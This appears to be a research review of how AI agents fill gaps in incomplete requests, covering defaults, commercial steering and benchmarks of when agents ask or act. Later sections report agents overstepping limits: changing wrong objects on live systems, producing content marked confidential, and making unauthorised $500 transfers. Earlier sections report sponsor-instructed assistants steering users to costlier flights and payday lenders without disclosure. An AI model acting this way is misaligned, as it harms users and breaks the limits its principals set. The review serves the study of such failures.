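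Requiring people to choose doesn't always produce the same result as the organisation's preferred default. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 studies of defaults. In the studies that tested both possible defaults and a required choice, the results of the required choice tended to be closer to those of the default the designer didn't want. Johnson and Goldstein's experiment is an exception, because required choice came within three points of the preset "yes". Where Lemken's pattern holds, the designer's preferred default moves people well away from what they would have said if asked. That may benefit them, as with saving, or benefit only the designer.

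Lemken also describes an experiment in which tourists in Indonesia could donate to a local environmental group. Some saw a blank space for the amount, and others saw a suggested figure. The suggestion seemed to matter more than whether the form asked people to agree or to object to it. An agent that asks "Shall I set a budget of $400?" may therefore get a different answer than one that asks "What is your budget?"

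### Choosing not to choose

Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) that people often have good reasons to leave a decision to someone else. They may be busy, know little about the subject, find the choice unpleasant, or not want to be responsible for it. Forcing them to decide overrides their choice not to, which Sunstein considers a form of paternalism. A default lets them focus on something else.

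Sunstein's argument is strong for a user who tells an agent, "Pick whatever seat you like," because that user has decided to delegate the choice. It is weaker for a user who never mentions baggage, because people can only choose not to choose if they know about the decision, at least in general terms, and this user may not. A broad instruction such as "sort out the details" probably covers the seat, but it is less clear that it covers a non-refundable fare.

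As a middle course, Sunstein suggests asking people whether they want to choose or would rather have the default. An agent could do this once for a whole class of decisions, for example by asking whether the user wants to approve seats and bags on future trips. This takes far less of the user's attention than asking about every booking and, unlike filling in the details silently, tells the user that there are choices to make.

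Sunstein accepts that active choosing is sometimes better, such as when people's preferences vary widely, when they would learn something useful by choosing, or when they have reason to distrust whoever sets the default. For example, a user has reason to distrust an agent that earns a commission on one of two flights.

### Telling people about the default

*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), by George Loewenstein and colleagues, found that defaults still affected people's choices when people were told about them. This suggests that defaults don't work only because people fail to notice them. The philosopher Luc Bovens had suggested in 2009 that nudges tend to work best when people are unaware of them. In the experiment, people filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which medical treatment someone wants if they become too ill to say. The preset options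 favoured prolonging life on some forms and comfort on others. The researchers told people about the defaults either before or after they filled in the form, then let them revise their answers.

Later studies mostly agree. Lemken found that disclosed defaults work about as well as undisclosed ones, and Patrik Michaelsen and Cass Sunstein reached the same conclusion in a 2023 review. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, adds that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge is disclosed. Someone who has packed a suitcase will probably reject a default of "no bag", and someone with no strong view will probably accept it, whether or not the agent explains the default.

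When an agent states its assumption, users who want something else can object, but most of the default's influence on undecided users remains. Stating the assumption still matters, because a user who knows that the agent chose the flight can ask why. To learn an undecided user's own view, though, the agent has to ask before it suggests an answer.

### From visible defaults to silent fills

People in these studies could usually see the default and change it. In the disclosure experiments, even those who received no warning had the form in front of them, so researchers were testing the effect of explaining a visible default. They didn't test what happens when people don't know there is a choice, as can happen to users when an agent fills a gap without telling them.

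This is likely to make an agent's guesses harder to shift than the defaults in the experiments, because a user has to notice a value before rejecting it. The conclusion is an inference, since none of these studies measured it. For a rough illustration, imagine 100 travellers who would ask for a checked bag if the agent put the question to them, and an agent that assumes they don't want one. Suppose that 47% of those who see the assumption let it stand, as in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, and that travellers notice silent fills 60% of the time and stated assumptions 95% of the time, as in the earlier flight example:

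| How the agent handles the bag | Travellers left without one |
|---|---|
| Asks, with nothing preset | 0 |
| Shows "no bag" as a preset choice that everyone sees | 47 |
| States the assumption | About 50 |
| Fills the gap silently | About 68 |

The real numbers would probably be lower, because people care more about an actual suitcase than about an imaginary move to another state. The order would change only if people were more willing to correct values they found themselves than values the agent pointed out.

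Some evidence from the savings plans supports this. In the 21 plans that Choi and colleagues studied, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase in their contributions, compared with 63% in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in the 21 plans may have been more aware of each increase. If so, people are quicker to reject a preset value when they can see it taking effect.

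In some ways, a silent fill might have less influence than a visible default. A user who never sees a value can't take it as advice or grow attached to it, so two of the three proposed mechanisms don't apply until the user finds out. An agent can also fit its guess to one person, whereas the company in Madrian and Shea's study gave everyone the same 3%. If the guess is what the user wanted, leaving it unchanged does no harm. But a bad guess can stay in place even without any psychological pull, because nobody knows to change it.

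Correcting an agent may also take more effort than the single click in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment. A user whose agent books the wrong ticket has to cancel it, explain the mistake and wait for a new booking. That effort may be closer to getting Chile's notarised statement than to ticking its box.

Lemken cites experiments in which a default kept affecting people's choices after the researchers had removed it, which suggests that people can come to prefer what they have been given. An agent that guesses its user doesn't want a bag, and books five trips that way, may change what the user regards as normal. If it then treats those trips as evidence of what the user wants, it is partly learning from its own guesses.

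## What AI systems put into the gaps and whose interests it serves

The company in Madrian and Shea's study chose its 3% savings rate deliberately. It is often harder to tell why an AI agent filled a gap with a particular value. The agent may have learned it in training, taken it from a web page, or inferred it from the user's earlier choices. A developer or seller may also have told the agent what to favour. An agent that books a particular airline to Boston might do so for any of these reasons, and the user could not tell which from the ticket.

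### What the model learned in training

Deep research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues studied what these agents do with incomplete questions. To learn what people leave out, they had three junior researchers spend two weeks asking one such agent, DR Tulu, questions from their own work. The agent couldn't hold a conversation, so a researcher who was unhappy with a report had to rewrite the question and start again.

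This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176, 45% added scope, such as a place, period or population, 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added a preference about the answer, such as what to compare. The figures don't show how often people's questions are incomplete in general, because the pairs came only from questions that the researchers had rewritten.

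Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. A language model scored each report from 0 to 1 on how well it met the need expressed in the complete question. These are the average scores for the complete questions and for the versions without any of the three kinds of detail:

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
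|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.46 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |

Removing only the preferences usually did less damage than removing the scope or the technical terms. In one example, the complete question was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

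The share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for didn't change significantly, even when the question had lost all three kinds of detail. A reader therefore couldn't tell from checking the sources that the report answered a different question.

The scores are a harsh measure of the agents' guesses, because they compare each report with the full question, which the agent never saw. No agent could have worked out from the shortened question that the patient had just had a tonsillectomy. The scores show how much worse a report is when nobody fills a gap correctly, and sometimes it is no worse. For example, a report on treating eczema with methotrexate got full marks whether or not the question said "moderate-to-severe".

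When given less information, the agents took fewer of their search terms from the user's question. In most cases, more of the terms came from outside the question, the earlier searches and the documents already found, and Wen and colleagues attribute these to the model's prior knowledge. The agents also found more new documents but didn't make more use of them in later searches. Reading more could hardly have helped in the tonsillectomy example, because an agent can't learn from a website which patients the user has in mind.

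In most runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. When the question was missing all three kinds of detail, this happened in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the test. GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. In the remaining runs, the agents stated an assumption and went ahead.

Runs with stated assumptions lost more quality than unaware runs in three of the four conditions. The agents weren't randomly assigned to state assumptions, so this doesn't show that stating one makes a report worse. They may have done so mainly when the gap was large, as Wen and colleagues suggest. For example, half of the questions might have a large gap that lowers the score by 0.4 points, and the other half a small gap that lowers it by 0.1. If an agent stated an assumption for half of the large gaps and a tenth of the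 small ones, those runs would lose an average of 0.35 points and the others 0.21, even if stating the assumption had no effect. The scores also don't measure the benefit of warning readers, who could correct the assumption and ask again.

Training sometimes enables a model to guess well. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, listed 60 requirements that a developer might have but not write down, for tasks such as giving travel advice and describing products. They counted a requirement as guessed if the model met it at least 98% of the time without being told to. The models did this in 41.1% of cases. They did best on format requirements (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, and much worse on requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. A majoritarian default works well for format because many users want the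 same one, but whether a weather warning is useful depends on the trip.

These guesses are also unstable. Results varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when a requirement was unstated as when it was stated. After a model update, performance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim, so a developer who relied on getting such text could have lost it without changing the prompt.

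Writing everything down made the requirements harder to follow. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each was given alone, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when 19 were given together. All of these models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at guessing unstated requirements and following longer lists.

### What the page suggests

An agent that shops on a website can also fill gaps with values from the page. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents to a simulated grocery shop to buy six items for a meal with friends. Each item came in two versions, and the user had told the agent only to select its "preferred product". The shop preselected one version in some runs and labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in others. The researchers varied which version the shop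 favoured, so an agent that ignored these cues would pick the favoured one about half the time.

The agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 86% of the time with a high reasoning setting. The satisfaction label had a stronger effect, which reasoning increased slightly, from 96% to 98%. The preselection therefore moved the agents' choices by about 36 to 42 points, compared with an average of 27 points in the studies of people, although the tasks were different.

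The averages don't show how much the models differed. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product only 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the preselection no longer visibly affected its choice. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99% of the time with high reasoning and 91% without.

None of these choices was wrong, since the user had expressed no preference between the two versions. Following a customer rating is sensible when two cartons of milk are otherwise similar. A preselection is weaker evidence, because a shop may preselect whatever earns it the most. But the shop controls both the rating and the preselection, and more careful reasoning doesn't make an agent safer if the shop has made up the rating.

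A product's position on the page is even weaker evidence of what the user wants. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) told shopping agents that the user had given no particular requirements and that they should choose for "a typical person". Each agent saw eight products in two rows, in random order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude the middle and Gemini the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it.

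Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom, so the same request could lead to a different purchase.

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether agents missed a plainly better deal. When eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9% of the time. The user would then have paid more for the same thing, so this is direct evidence of a loss, unlike a preference for the left-hand column. The loss was small, though, and the shop was simulated.

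### What the user has chosen before

A user's past choices can be a better source for filling gaps than training or the page. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveller may never have thought to rule out long layovers, but might have avoided such flights before.

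They tested this idea with 267 people and choices between lotteries, such as a certain small payment or a chance of a larger one. Each person made 13 choices and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Later, they made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these in three ways:

| What the model knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
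| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two earlier choices were enough to predict new choices as well as the written instructions did, provided they came from the more revealing questions. The main problem seemed to be that people struggled to describe what they wanted. When Claude wrote instructions based on someone's 13 choices, a second copy of Claude using those instructions correctly predicted 73% of the new choices.

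Past choices outperformed instructions by only three points. They worked better for 46% of people, while instructions worked better for 28%, and the rest did equally well with both. Among people for whom the method mattered, only 56% picked the one that worked better for them, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

An agent can use both sources, but when they disagree it has to choose which to follow. In such cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two agents with the same information about a user can therefore fill the same gap differently.

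Even with 13 past choices, the model was wrong about a quarter of the time. Those choices were unusually good evidence because they were recent, concerned the same kind of decision, and were the person's own. A record of five past flights may include trips that an employer paid for or an agent chose.

### Habits that favour certain companies

Coding agents often choose products for their users. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real software projects without naming any tools. Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, which lists the results, shows that the agent chose Stripe in 64 of 70 responses about payments and GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 responses about automated testing and release. In 12 of the 20 categories, it sometimes wrote its own code instead of using an existing product.

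These choices can take effect without the user noticing. A programmer using autocomplete sees each suggestion and accepts or rejects it, but an agent asked to "add a database" may choose one, install it and write code that depends on it. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether agents disclose such choices.

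Models may share a strong preference for one company because they trained on similar code, rather than because of a commercial bias. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that when agents proposed code changes, the ready-made code they chose closely followed the conventions of each programming language. Following a convention often helps the user, because colleagues are more likely to know the tool.

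*The Invisible Hand* (2025) found a more lopsided pattern when seven models wrote code for speech recognition, with more than 78.7% of the results using Google's services. A habit shared across models is a more likely explanation than a Google model promoting its own company's products. If each model contributed equally and one chose Google every time, the other six would still have to choose it about 75% of the time on average.

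Amplifying also found that some models chose different tools when it asked the same questions in English and in Chinese. This difference is better explained by habits learned from training text than by a fixed preference for a sponsor. But Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack* lists vendor influence as a factor in agents' choices, alongside training data, the project's constraints and the user's settings. Amplifying addresses its findings to companies that want agents to pick their products, so it has a reason to stress how much these choices matter.

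Counting an agent's choices can't separate these causes, so these counts don't establish own-brand bias. To test for it, researchers would need to compare a company's model with its rivals' models on the same requests. The counts also don't show that users lost anything, since many programmers would have chosen Stripe themselves. But a habit that agents share can still hurt the companies they overlook. In the tests by Allouah and colleagues, the agents never bought some brands of stapler.

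### When a seller's interest is in the instructions

Researchers can test for commercial bias by adding a sponsor and seeing whether the agent's choices change. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu et al., 2026) did this, and *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The *system prompt*, a developer's standing instructions to a model, said that the assistant worked for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai. The assistant had two flights with similar schedules to choose from, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700.

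On average, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. Individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. A traveller who followed that advice would have paid at least $500 extra. When the user asked to book the cheaper flight, the open models still brought up the sponsored one 42% of the time, and in 72% of those cases they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship.

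In another experiment, the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at high cost, and the user described money troubles. The open models mentioned the lenders or their loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts came from a keyword search that would also include warnings against the lenders, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings inflated the counts by less than 2%.

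Such results depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In an early version of the flight test, Maier, Sopa and colleagues got a rate of only 4.7% because the model judging the replies ran out of space before giving a verdict.

They also found that users had a simple defence: asking first for a neutral comparison table reduced recommendations of the sponsored flight to 1.0% for the open models and zero for the OpenAI ones. But a user who doesn't know about the sponsorship has little reason to ask for a table, and an agent that books the flight without showing any options gives them no chance to.

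A "Sponsored" label on a shop's page had the opposite effect on the shopping agents tested by Allouah and colleagues, reducing a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. The shop's own "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to between 20% and 43%. Sponsorship probably had different effects in the two studies because the Mumbai assistants received it from their developer, whose instructions models treat as authoritative, while the shopping agents saw it as advertising. An agent that resists advertisements on web pages may therefore still follow its own developer's commercial interest.

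### Steering and harm

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much a chatbot could influence people's choices. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column gives people's average accuracy in naming the promoted books, counting those who noticed no promotion as zero.

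| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

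The labels helped people recognise the promotion but didn't significantly reduce its effect. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which people kept a default after researchers told them about it.

The evidence of harm is much weaker. After choosing, people could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, but most of those who had wanted to keep their book still did.

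The result might be different with real sponsors. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the others on average, but a real seller might pay to promote something overpriced. The sponsored flight to Mumbai is closer to that case, but no traveller bought it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns against treating a model's choice of product as a measure of what the user gains or loses. It also suggests that a seller could influence an agent's choice through the questions the agent asks. For example, an airline with expensive, comfortable seats would gain if the agent asked about legroom but not price.

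### Whether assistants leave the choice to the user

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models supported users' control over their own decisions. A language model wrote 500 requests for each of six behaviours. Another model scored each reply, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The scores are therefore not the percentage of replies in which a model behaved well.

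On one behaviour, asking for crucial information that the user had left out, the average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. The four newest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. A developer who adds an instruction about length might therefore unintentionally stop a model from asking questions.

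In another test, the user stated an unusual preference, such as a liking for palindromes, and faced a decision in which following it would mean giving up money or another conventional benefit. The average score for respecting the preference was 42.1%. The stated preference left no gap to fill, so a model that steered the user towards the money was replacing that preference with what most people would want. Anthropic's models scored highest across the six behaviours overall but lowest on this one, at 25.1%.

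In a third test, the user asked the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, gave reasons why the assistant should decide, and said they would act on the answer. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% for leaving the decision to the user, followed by Google's at 42.5%, Meta's at 30.3%, OpenAI's at 26.1% and xAI's at 17.8%. The assistants typically expressed hesitation but still recommended what to do.

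Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat these scores as targets. An experienced user may know that a request is ambiguous and prefer a useful guess to a question. A user may also choose to let the assistant decide, and by Sunstein's argument, refusing to do so could itself be paternalistic.

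## Tests of whether agents notice gaps and stop

Sturgeon and colleagues scored what assistants wrote in reply to users. An agent can also act, so a test of an agent has to check what it did. If an agent deletes a folder and then asks whether the user wanted to keep it, the question comes too late.

### Removing information from a complete task

Most of these tests start from a task with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Researchers remove one piece of information or make it vague, keep the rest as close to the original as they can, and give the agent both versions. They judge both attempts by the result that the complete instructions call for. The complete version also shows whether the agent can do the task at all. If the agent succeeds only with the complete instructions, the missing or vague detail probably caused the failure.

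Removing a detail doesn't always create a gap, because the agent may find it elsewhere or not need it. Scale AI, the company behind LHAW, checks for this by running agents on each altered task and sorting the tasks by whether the outcome changed. The standard is strict, as it was for the research agents, because a different but sensible choice counts as a failure.

*AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents handle everyday tasks, distinguishes five responses to a gap: asking a clarifying question, stating an assumption, filling the gap silently, asking while going ahead, and leaving out the affected part without saying so. Other tests merge some of these categories. AM-BENCH, for example, counts a run as asking even if the agent carries on without an answer.

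### Missing goals, inputs and rules

Huang, Li and colleagues made six altered versions of each of AM-BENCH's 48 tasks. Three versions each make one element (the goal, the inputs or the constraints) ambiguous, and the other three each leave one out. The researchers tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). They ran each model in each harness three times on every original and altered task, for a total of 20,160 runs.

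A run counted as complete if the agent produced the right result by the required steps, and as compliant if it broke none of the rules in the full instructions. A run succeeded only if it was both. Nobody answered the agents' questions.

| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
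| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Inputs ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Inputs missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Much of the drop for missing goals was unavoidable. An agent told only where a file is can't know that the user wants a line count, and if it stops to ask, it gets no answer and its run counts as incomplete. But 86.2% of these runs were incomplete and only 31.8% contained a question, so in at least 54% the agent neither finished the task nor asked about it.

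The few successes were also unreliable. When the goal was missing, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts in 23.8% of cases, but all three times in only 3.4%, so a user can't count on an agent that guessed correctly once to do so again.

The agents succeeded little more than a third as often with ambiguous inputs as with complete instructions, even though they used an average of 181,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) rather than 107,000. Longer searches don't necessarily make agents more careful. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested agents on tasks with missing records. Adding irrelevant records led them to make about one more lookup per task, with no clear change in how often they acted.

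Agents asked about a missing goal more than twice as often as about an ambiguous one. This supports the finding by Pu and colleagues that a missing detail can be easier to spot than a vague one, and counts against the argument by Huang, Zhang and colleagues that ambiguity is easier to notice. Agents asked about missing constraints and ambiguous constraints almost equally often.

Good results with complete instructions also didn't predict good results with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates when nothing was missing, at about 84% and 82%, but the lowest averages across the altered versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average, 24.8%. Both GPT models asked less often than DeepSeek V4 Flash, so stopping to ask more doesn't explain their lower averages.

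### Scoring agents on rules they never saw

When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more runs than they did with complete instructions, but none of those runs succeeded. The zero success rate is easy to misread because Huang, Li and colleagues scored the agents on rules they hadn't been given.

They also removed clues to the rules. In the scheduling task, the altered request invites the agent to use validation material, and the tool's description changes too. The complete description warns that the tool exposes protected credentials and isn't needed, while the altered one reads only "Get the complete validation packet for this task".

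When the instructions stated the rules, the agents complied in 98.7% of runs. The zero therefore shows that they didn't work out unstated rules for themselves and seldom asked about them, not that they ignore rules. A user who forgets to say that some files are private would probably get no warning before an agent opened them.

The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because the agents still had a warning. In the scheduling task, the request included an instruction not to retrieve anything clearly secret, but the tool descriptions presented the protected material as part of the final submission. Across tasks with ambiguous constraints, fewer than half of the runs complied.

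Huang, Li and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. This raised the success rate by 24.1 points when the goal was missing but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing.

The gap comes mainly from how often the agents asked. Among runs with a question, the replacement would rescue 76% when the goal was missing and 65% when the constraints were missing. But agents asked in only 4.9% of the runs without constraints, so the replacement would rescue only about 3% of those runs. The estimate is generous because it assumes users would supply everything missing and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

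### Vague targets and potential damage

Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on system maintenance tasks such as deleting old branches and restarting services. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. Each family has 32 versions of the request, for a total of 2,208. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how clearly they identify its target (four levels) and how much damage could result (two levels).

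The agents could act without asking for confirmation. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had taken the intended action, changed the wrong object or done more than necessary. A run was a *safe success* if the agent took only the intended action. In any other run where the agent acted, it had *overstepped*.

The clearest requests named one specific object, while the vaguest used phrases such as "the old one" when several objects fitted. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that succeeded safely fell from 67.9% with the clearest requests to 8.6% with the vaguest, and the share that changed a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Some agents became more cautious with vague requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code acted in 65.3% of runs with the clearest requests and 36.4% with the vaguest, but DeepSeek V4 went only from 82.9% to 81.3%.

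Potential damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request concerned a contained system and 64.0% when it concerned a shared or live one, where a mistake would affect other people and might be permanent. Under the break-even rule, agents should have asked much more often when the possible loss was larger. Ji and colleagues note that this was a weaker test than the one for targets because it compared only two levels, but the effect was close to zero for all five combinations of model and harness.

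Their abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of "runs" crossed at least one boundary. This is the share of runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%:

| Model and harness | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked | Overstepped, among runs that acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
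| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |

DeepSeek V4 nearly always acted, so it had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps. Out of every 100 requests, it handled about 15 more correctly than Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, overstepped on 19 more, and asked 43 fewer questions. If an overstep means deleting a colleague's work, the agent that asks more questions is probably the better choice.

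The agents exceeded their scope most often on systems where one change has many effects. They did so in 59.8% of runs on tasks that changed live deployments or traffic routing, compared with 16.0% on software release tasks, which usually changed a single object. Rates in actual use could be lower, since a company's staff may confirm an agent's actions and the company's records may show which object the user means.

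### Testing whether agents also go ahead when they should

An agent that always asks would get full marks on a test with only incomplete requests. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should go ahead. The other task differs by a single change that means the agent should ask or decline. The agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always asking both score zero, and acting at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

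Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini correctly went ahead on 90.5% of the complete tasks and correctly stopped on 65.4% of the others. Opus's rates were 76.5% and 79.0%, making it the only model that was better at stopping than at going ahead.

Newer models weren't always better at stopping. GPT-5.5 went ahead correctly more often than GPT-5 (87.4% against 74.6%) but stopped correctly less often (61.1% against 69.8%). Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped correctly more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but they are also larger models. None of these tests covers the models released since.

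Telling an agent to ask more questions can make it ask needless ones. *Ambig-DS* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, compared two sets of instructions about when to ask. With the more permissive set, agents asked about most of the ambiguous tasks but also about many that were fully specified. With the stricter set, they asked fewer needless questions but also fewer necessary ones.

### Why a missing rule prompts so few questions

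In UnderSpecBench, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but vagueness about what to do had a less steady effect. For example, Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, 63.1% at the third and 49.6% at the vaguest. Greater potential damage only raised the share of runs in which it asked from 42.0% to 47.1%.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to what the agent can see. If three branches fit "the old one", the agent can list them and ask which one the user means, but it has no such list when the request is vague about what to do. A request that could cause more damage may not be missing any facts, so nothing in it prompts the agent to ask.

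Their explanation also fits missing rules, which don't keep an agent from finishing. A command to delete a branch won't run without the branch's name, but it will run if the user forgot to mention that a colleague still needs the branch. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which proposes a check before an agent acts, calls the missing name a *specification gap*. It calls the second case an *authority gap*, meaning that the user hasn't clearly approved the step.

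The rates in AM-BENCH fit this account, since agents asked far more often when the goal was missing than when the constraints were. AgentAbstain's results by category fit it too. Agents did best when they lacked a tool the task required, with an average score of 67%. They averaged 51% on requests that left out a necessary detail, such as which patient or which order, and 39% on requests with several possible meanings. For example, "clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing, and an agent can carry out any of the three. Agents did worst when two sources contradicted each other, with an average of 28%. In that case, an agent can pick one source and finish the task.

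Agents seem to stop mostly when something blocks them. This is an inference from separate tests, because nobody has taken the same missing rule and varied only whether it blocks the agent. If the inference is right, developers can get agents to ask about missing rules more often by making those rules required values. For example, a harness could block payments until the user sets a spending limit.

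When nothing blocked agents from continuing, the possibility of harm did little to make them stop. Liu and colleagues found that agents stopped correctly in 58.5% of cases when the task would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% when it only required a report.

### Failing to notice and failing to ask

An agent that doesn't ask may have missed the gap, or it may have noticed it and gone ahead anyway. Training it to spot gaps won't help in the second case. *Ambig-SWE*, a test for coding agents, treats detecting a gap, asking about it and using the answer as three separate skills.

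In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared the first two skills using 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. They asked ten models to answer each question and, separately, to judge whether it was ambiguous.

GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but asked for clarification on only 0.3% when told to answer them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it also asked about 5.4% of the clear ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages generally made them ask less. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards models for useful-looking answers and so discourages them from showing doubt, but they didn't test this.

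The 75.5% overstates how well GPT-4.1 recognized ambiguity, because the model also called 51.8% of the clear questions ambiguous. If it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about 654 times, and 220 of those requests would have been unnecessary. Being told to judge ambiguity may have led the model to look for other readings. The models are also old, and answering trivia is unlike using tools as an agent.

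AgentAbstain includes tasks in which the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started, such as a label saying that nobody may delete a file. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead after a tool had shown it the reason. The agents may not have understood what they saw, but some wrote about the problem before ignoring it. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was unavailable and then made unauthorised transfers of $500.

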